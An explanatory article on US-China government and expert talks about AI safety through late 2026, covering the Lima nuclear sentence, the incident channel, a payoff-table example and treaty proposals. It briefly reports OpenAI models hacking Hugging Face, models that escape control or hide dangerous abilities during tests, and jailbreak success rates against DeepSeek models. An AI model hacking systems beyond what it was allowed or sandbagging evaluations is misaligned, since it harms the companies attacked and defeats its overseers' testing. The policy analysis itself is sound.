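# US-China Talks on AI Safety and Engagement with Chinese AI Companies

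## What the talks are and what they have produced so far

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the world, and each wants to be ahead of the other. Since November 2023 their governments have also talked, with long breaks, about how to keep those systems from causing disasters. They have signed no treaty. The official record up to December 2026 consists of two sessions between government teams, a shared sentence on nuclear weapons, plans for regular dialogue and for a hotline for warning each other of serious AI accidents, and some remarks by leaders and ministers. Scholars, company researchers and former officials from the two countries meet far more often, with less publicity.

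### Why rivals would discuss safety at all

An AI system can cause trouble outside the country that built it. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Something similar to that escape and break-in has already happened within one country. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, as Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had warned in May that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in AI Safety China, the newsletter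 of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

Both governments also worry about people neither of them controls. If American companies restrict access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but a Chinese company releases an equally capable one to the public, criminal groups will use the Chinese model. The same is true with the countries reversed. Controls in only one country would then be nearly useless, an argument that *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* attributes to many in Washington. The article appeared in Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter whose writer has taken part in unofficial US-China meetings.

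Another motive for the talks is to learn about the rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese experts recognize this motive, which makes the Chinese side careful about what it offers. Some of them fear that joint testing of models would become a way of spying on Chinese companies.

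### The words the negotiators use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The leading American developers mostly sell access to theirs and keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own servers. Chinese companies more often release open-weight models, whose weights are published. Anyone can run or alter these models, and nobody can recall them. Both attackers and defenders can use them. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his staff had first tried to fight off the summer's attack with closed American models. The safeguards on those models blocked them, and they turned to an open one from China, Roytburg writes.

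Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. According to Geopolitechs, American experts at the unofficial meetings often call it a realistic place to begin, because two countries can compare testing methods without handing over their models.

Export controls are government limits on selling listed technology abroad. Here the term mainly refers to US limits on advanced AI chips, which Chinese officials want loosened. Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models.

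Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between non-government experts, and in Track 1.5 talks officials join the experts in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Early talks between rivals usually aim for confidence-building measures, which are small steps, such as notifications, that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces or technology. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

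Two delegations can agree to discuss "AI safety" and arrive with agendas that barely overlap, because they understand the term differently. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese participants in Track 2 meetings tend to bring up chip restrictions, the filing of models with regulators, content rules and copyright, while the Americans want to discuss catastrophic risks and the possibility that future AI agents escape control.

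### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

The US and Chinese governments first announced official talks on AI after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese government listed the AI dialogue among many agreed exchanges. Neither government published an agenda or said which officials would take part.

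The two governments held their first talks on AI six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from several technical and economic agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which looks back over the earlier meetings. The talks produced no joint statement and no project, and each government published its own account. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry.

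Both sides said they wanted to continue the talks and later agreed to a second round, but it did not take place while Biden was in office. Some on the US side were privately unhappy with the Geneva talks, partly because China had sent so many diplomats and generalists.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only substantive result of this early period. Both governments recorded the point in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than most of what came later. Geopolitechs calls it the first time the two countries had confirmed, at leader level and in formal political language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

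The Lima agreement is a single sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government said whether it also covers AI that might sort radar data, assess a warning or propose targets. Such AI matters because a president who has four minutes to act on a machine's recommendation has only limited control. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. According to AI Safety China, he wants the two governments to turn the Lima sentence into detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

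It is hard to say how much the May session in Geneva contributed to the November agreement in Lima. A cautious reading is that this one meeting of officials helped put AI on the leaders' agenda. AI Safety China goes further and writes that the session "produced" the agreement. The timing fits, but the presidents agreed on the sentence themselves, six months later, and the public accounts of Geneva mention nothing like it.

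### Two years without a session, and Claude Mythos

The official dialogue stalled after Lima, and by May 2026 the Geneva session was still the only one held. The United States hosted a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and did not invite China. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, officials showed little interest in restarting the dialogue, though some people had expected them to. When the two governments did negotiate about AI, the subject was chips. Track 2 talks continued during this period.

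By most accounts, the change in the spring of 2026 came from Claude Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. It proved unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and could apparently also chain them together into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to a small circle of partners and vetted security researchers. It could not publicly describe many of the flaws the model had found, because most had not yet been fixed. Governments outside the United States also reacted. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure in the country, asking boards and senior managers to review their defences.

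Washington had to consider how soon China could build something similar to Mythos. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian tester of frontier models, reportedly found that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the best American models by about eight months. Geopolitechs, which collects these estimates, argues that if a Chinese Mythos is less than a year away, the United States cannot handle the danger by supervising only its own companies. Making American companies wait for safety reviews would also let Chinese companies catch up faster, unless China did the same.

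The dates fit this story. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing, and mentioned threats from non-state actors. In early May The Wall Street Journal reported plans for recurring conversations, which could cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by small groups with powerful open tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's CNBC interview around the time of the summit is stronger evidence than the timing. In a single answer, he went from the jump in ability that Mythos represented to the coming talks with China.

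Mythos explains the American change of mind better than the Chinese one, though. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to government talks on AI. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos. They are close to the government but do not represent it. Still, their remarks suggest that China was already at least somewhat open to talks.

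### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. That is all China has officially announced on the subject. The White House had published its own account on 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". After Guo spoke, Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue.

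Bessent and Trump discussed the planned AI talks in interviews, and their accounts do not quite match. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for best practices, "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He counted the talks among the trip's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said "That could be", then said they are hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had talked of checking the brakes before setting off, which sounds like a wider agenda than Bessent's. Nobody published the topics, format or attendees.

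Some news aggregators nevertheless describe a US-China pact on AI safety signed in May or June 2026. The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, but neither has ever referred to a pact, and later events count heavily against one. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a review of the summit by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, found "few major new deals." In July, Reuters reported that the two sides still had to set dates for their first AI talks under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Governments can sign a pact before holding any talks on its subject, but that would be unusual.

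### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks began about eighteen weeks after the summit, rather than four to eight. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for a round of trade negotiations. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the trade discussion in some detail and reported in one line that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China Daily published the report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

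Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the ministry's full phrase, which was the first dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. State television's account, republished in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, adds that He and Bessent acted as the lead figures for their countries. Tariff negotiators therefore handled AI in New York, after diplomats and security officials had handled it in Geneva.

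Bessent said that the United States proposed a mechanism in New York for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The Chinese statements about that session do not mention this proposal or report any from China.

Xi then travelled to Washington for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, before the two presidents met, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Xi's remarks that day suggest he wanted to go further. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. He said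 AI "must be kept under human control". Xi also wanted looser chip controls that week.

The White House published the results late on the night of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for advanced AI, and in official American texts it does not mean AI that surpasses human beings. The late hour explains some of the confusion in the coverage. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said the summit had ended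 "without a formal AI agreement", but it went online a few hours before the White House published the results.

The two governments issued separate announcements and no joint text, but the announcements agree closely on the main items. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", almost the same words as the American announcement, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Such similar wording suggests that officials negotiated it together. This makes the September agreement the best-documented result since Lima.

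The White House and Xinhua accounts differ slightly. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while Xinhua said the next round would be "in" November. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chinese officials want AI governance to run through the United Nations, so the two governments are opposed on this point.

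Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each would give the other. Bessent had talked of threats to national security, while a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, talked of models that escape or get out of control. A theft of model weights might fit Bessent's description but not the commentary's, and a runaway model that a company shut down within the hour might fit only the commentary's. Deciding which events count is part of designing the channel, and in September the two sides had agreed only that there should be one.

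The same commentary, republished as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives the fullest public account of what was supposed to follow. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary lists three directions: common standards for classifying and grading AI risks; the scope, deadlines and information requirements for reporting incidents, and the consequences for a side that fails to report; and a broader exchange in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The list reflects what the Chinese side wants, and no American official has publicly confirmed it as the agenda.

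### Shenzhen, and the session promised for November

Trump and Xi met again in November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

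This appears to go further than Lima, extending from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But it is weaker in other respects. Human "involvement" is a lower bar than human "control", since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets is involved. The claim also rests on Bessent's word. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a broad principle Xi had already stated in September. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. Until China confirms what Bessent described, or either government puts it in writing, it is best treated as an American report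 of a conversation.

The dialogue session was due in November, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had taken place, and so no list of participants.

There are few public statements about the new dialogue's first meeting. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* records that on 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it. On 6 November He Lifeng spoke with Bessent and Greer by video. The three had handled AI in New York, but the Chinese account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. It says that He's side expressed "serious concern" about new US trade restrictions. A few days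 later Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that the administration had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the warning channel. The account of his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention a session. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The description appeared beside an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which suggested that the two sides next discuss the duties developers should meet before they release a system.

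The promised session was more likely delayed, as the first one was between May and September, than held without public reports. Both governments had announced it in advance and had reasons to publicize it. Officials could still have met quietly in November, since Xinhua gave the New York session only one sentence on the day. Either government could also argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange.

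## The case for modest talks without a treaty

How much the missing November session matters depends on what the talks are for. Several American analysts think talks can make both countries safer even without a treaty, as long as officials and scientists keep exchanging information. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns with the other. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

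His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer holds a similar view, as do Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat. Some Chinese scholars agree. According to AI Safety China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on narrow subjects where the two countries clearly share a risk.

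Supporters of modest talks argue that a model built in either country can do harm in both, and that each government will act on safety mainly out of self-interest. Without information, each will assume that the other is reckless and be tempted to cut corners itself. Supporters say talks can correct that assumption even without trust or binding terms.

### Shared dangers and selfish motives

The claim about shared harm is the easiest to defend. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) argues that somebody can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether a company builds it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Americans therefore have a direct interest in how well Chinese companies protect their models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Singer and Knight 2026) reports that standard tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's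 models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. Harm can also spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) cites two scholars who think a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from inside each country, guided by "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest". Events in 2026 give him some support. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. By July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent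 AI risks* (2026). China is moving towards a similar system, in which companies would have to keep their most capable models closed and offer them only to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*. Each government was acting in its own interest, partly out of fear that the other country would use the models to attack it. Both will limit who can use a dangerous model, but this does not show that they are willing to develop such models more slowly.

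Knight and Singer offer an older case from genetics. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that newborn twins carried genes he had secretly edited. Scientists around the world objected, and a bipartisan group of US senators introduced a resolution calling for the two countries to cooperate to prevent similar incidents. The Chinese government had first praised the work, but it then punished He Jiankui, outlawed unauthorized editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee, though no treaty obliged it to. The comparison is limited because China did not stand to gain anything from gene-edited babies like the military and commercial advantages of AI.

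MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as their model. On their reading, Biden and Xi each wanted humans to control nuclear decisions anyway, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander think future understandings on AI could come about in the same way. In the meantime, they want government technical experts to meet regularly on a short list of problems: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions or even try to agree on shared norms. Like Sheehan and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for safety promises.

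On this reading of Lima, both presidents would have kept humans in charge anyway, so what they gained by saying so must have been information. Each heard from the other something he could previously only guess.

### What officials can learn from a rival they do not trust

If leaders know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails, Sheehan writes, they "will understandably assume the worst". He presents this as a reasonable inference and gives no evidence about what leaders believe. There is plenty of evidence of general suspicion. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy notes that US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude at work after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it. But these are fears of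 spying and sabotage, which a government can have without believing that its rival neglects safety. Talks about testing would do more to address concerns about neglected safety than fears of spying and sabotage.

Talks can go ahead despite mutual suspicion. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings Institution podcast episode, former US officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass discuss the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Washington think tank has run with Tsinghua University for seven years. Edelman says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", in which both governments are anxious that AI could lead them into a conflict neither wants.

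Sheehan explains how talks can be informative even when governments distrust each other. He wants them to build American officials' confidence in China's understanding, meaning the belief that Chinese officials and scientists know what the technology can do, how it could go wrong and how to reduce the danger. He considers confidence in China's intentions, meaning the belief that China will do what it promises, unrealistic for now and also unnecessary.

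Suppose a Chinese delegate says that his government takes "very seriously" the risk of a model escaping human control. His American counterpart has no reason to take his word for it, but she can ask how Chinese laboratories distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that hides it during a test, or what result would make them delay a release. A team that has worked on the problem can describe false alarms and methods that failed, while an inexperienced team will fall back on general statements. Detailed answers are hard to fake because preparing convincing ones would require doing much of the actual work.

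By this standard, Chinese delegates should have more to say than they did in Geneva in 2024. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the lab's results similar to his company's. In July 2025 the lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. Chinese researchers were publishing roughly 60 percent more papers a month on frontier model safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a Jewish World Review column.

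A government can understand a danger and run the risk anyway, and the scientists who understand it best may have no say in the decision. Sheehan accepts that a good discussion guarantees nothing and has to be combined with a careful assessment of the other side's interests. But understanding still matters to his argument, because self-interest can lead a government to guard only against risks it knows about. If Chinese regulators had never heard of models that behave well only during tests, self-interest would not lead them to look for them.

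Some former US officials value the talks as a way to learn about China's AI development. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI and into its successes and failures. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reports. This argument can appeal to Americans who have no interest in cooperation. It also adds to Chinese caution, because the question about delaying a release would interest an intelligence analyst as much as a safety researcher.

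### A worked example

A simple game shows when information of this kind can change what a government does. Two governments each decide whether to make their companies test new models for severe dangers before release or to race without testing. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | The rival tests | The rival races |
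|---|---|---|
| This government tests | 4 | 1 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both test their models. A government does worst if it tests while its rival races, because it falls behind and still faces the danger from the rival's models.

If this government judges that the rival will test with probability *p*, then on average testing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Testing is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above one half.

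Suppose officials initially put the chance that the other country will test at 40 percent. Racing is then worth 2.4 and testing 2.2, so they race. After a year of detailed technical meetings, they raise their estimate to 60 percent. Testing is now worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so they test. Their decision changed without a treaty or any change in the technology or in what either country wants.

If the payoff for racing against a rival that tests rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting military superiority, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is one more than testing whatever *p* is, so a government would race even if it were certain its rival would test. Both governments end up with 2 when they could have had 4, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma, and talks alone would not change that. As the payoff rises from 3 towards 4, a government needs to be more confident that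 its rival will test before testing is the better choice. At 3.5, it must think the chance is above two thirds. At 4 or more, testing is never the better choice, however confident the government is.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) works out the theory behind games like this one. In its model, each government knows its own inclination to arm but not its rival's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a few would arm whatever happened. Governments that are almost as inclined to arm may do so as a precaution against those few, which gives slightly calmer governments a reason to do the same, and in the end everybody may arm. If governments that would always arm are rare enough, talks beforehand can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, even though nobody can enforce what anyone says. Talks are useless if both governments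 would always arm.

A government wants its rival to hold back regardless of its own plans, a difficulty that Baliga and Sjöström take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In the first version of the example, a racer gets 3 if the rival tests and 2 if it does not, so a racer has good reason to promise that it will test. Baliga and Sjöström's solution only partly avoids this problem, because the most aggressive governments still send the same friendly message as the peaceful ones. A promise to test is therefore poor evidence that a government will do so. Detailed knowledge of testing is better evidence because it takes years to acquire, which supports Sheehan's distinction. Still, this knowledge mainly shows that a rival could test, and *p* also depends on whether it wants to.

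Past attempts at arms control have had mixed results. In 1913 Germany rebuffed Winston Churchill's proposal to pause battleship building, and in 1935 it signed a naval accord with Britain that Hitler did not intend to keep. The American and Soviet ban on some nuclear tests in 1963 succeeded. These examples, which come from Baliga and Sjöström, offer little support for talks without a treaty, since the success was a treaty. The 1935 accord, which failed, was more or less a treaty too. A closer precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in them.

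### Which game the two governments are playing

The case for talks depends heavily on what a lead in AI is worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that governments care more about being ahead than about being safe. However, its formula for a country's security includes only that country's capability and its rival's, with no term for accidents, so racing is the better choice by assumption. Officials may still think this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

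*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that winning the race is so valuable. A country might need to be many generations of models ahead before its lead became decisive, and a rival that fell behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. If China is less than a year behind, as the estimates after Mythos suggested, an American lead of that size may not deserve a payoff of 5. But the paper's payoff table is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

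The size of the shared danger also affects whether rivals race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race or slow down while a common disaster becomes more likely the further they get ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Similarly, in the example above, if the payoff for a joint race falls from 2 to below 1, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Talks that convinced both governments that the danger is severe could therefore achieve more than talks in which each reassured the other about its conduct.

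The payoffs also depend on how much a country loses by holding back. China already requires companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan writes that its rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. Those tests began as a way to control content, and tests for severe dangers could take longer. But if testing delays a release by only a few weeks, a rival that skips it gains little, and the payoffs look more like the version with the 3. Stopping development for a year would give the rival a much larger advantage. Information could therefore help the two governments when the subject is testing, while the same governments could face a prisoner's dilemma when the subject is a pause. This is probably the best reason to begin with testing, but it also shows the limit of what modest talks can do. Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models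 before deployment, which is the easier subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

More information does not always help. According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory that warns of a dangerous capability also hints at how advanced it is. In his model, a rival that fully believes the warning may respond by speeding up. If the laboratory gives warnings only to reduce the risk of an accident, they still reduce that risk overall, and a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to cause a rival to speed up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that when each company can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. Ding writes about laboratories, and Fudenberg and Koh mainly about companies, but governments could easily behave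 in the same ways.

### Whether modest talks are fast enough

The main objection to modest talks is that AI may move too fast for them. Four months passed between the agreement in Beijing and the first session in New York. In the first of those months, Anthropic released Fable 5 and withdrew it after the US government's order. Hass says that progress in the Brookings talks has been "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. Such uneven progress is tolerable when learning about a rival over seven years, but much less so if the models under discussion are out of date by the next meeting.

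Some people who favour talks have therefore asked for more. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to begin discussing how to slow development. In the same month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. If they are right about the danger, better tests and more knowledge of the rival will not be enough.

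Sheehan concedes much of this. He writes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on where the technology goes, and that in that case "we will need to adapt quickly". He defends it as a starting point that avoids the disappointment of unrealistic early goals. He does not say what would show that it had failed. That matters because the two governments needed four months to arrange one meeting and have given little sign that they can adapt quickly. But a treaty would take longer to negotiate than a technical exchange, and its negotiators would need agreed tests and counterparts who understood them. The modest talks might by then have supplied both.

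## The case for talks that lead to a binding agreement

Advocates of a binding agreement want the talks to produce those tests and counterparts deliberately, to prepare for a deal. They doubt that information alone will restrain two rivals who each expect winning to bring lasting superiority, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Rules that both sides could check would weaken the incentive to race, because neither could race for long before the other noticed and did the same.

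The proposals range in ambition from a ban on a single use of AI to a merger between a leading American AI company and a leading Chinese one.

### What the two governments would agree

Dario Amodei presented the smallest proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. He asked governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). According to Roytburg, governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. At the same meeting, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

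The US government immediately rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and he opposed any new global structure to constrain it (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). This is weak evidence that Beijing would sign a limit on Chinese companies, because shared governance is easier to support than such a limit.

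*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay Amodei published eleven days before the meeting, proposes three steps and leaves China to the last. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps may overlap, and he does not want companies to stop training models.

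Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, would approach Beijing much sooner. They argue that export controls can only delay China from getting very powerful AI, so the United States should plan for a world in which both countries have it. Under their deal, Washington would first convince Chinese leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine their authority. They reason that leaders who feel less threatened have less cause to cut corners on safety or to consider something drastic, such as an early invasion of Taiwan. The two governments would then agree on guardrails to keep either side's systems from causing a catastrophe, and on ways to verify those guardrails. Brundage and Werner are clearer about the order of these steps than about the deal's content, and they propose no limit on the size of models and set no date.

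Plan A, from the long scenario *AI 2040*, is far more specific. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to one reader's *Executive summary*, by 2029 each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models, while existing ones keep running. Governments then negotiate for a long time before training resumes.

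The planners made the pause temporary because they expect a permanent one to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly in worse conditions. A long pause would also give anyone who cheats more time to build something in secret. They still regard a much longer halt, which they call Plan S, as a serious alternative, and one of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to Plan S. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run and ban research leading towards superintelligence until the world could develop AI safely.

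The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think limits on AI are the wrong thing to negotiate. The United States and Russia could spend the savings from cutting their nuclear arsenals on something more useful, but a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines, faster science and a great deal of wealth. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, unlike a missile, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) acknowledge that a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one for itself.

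The proposed solution is to merge a leading AI lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged lab enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of all others. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power to run the model roughly equally, because a government that could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs would gain little from sharing the model.

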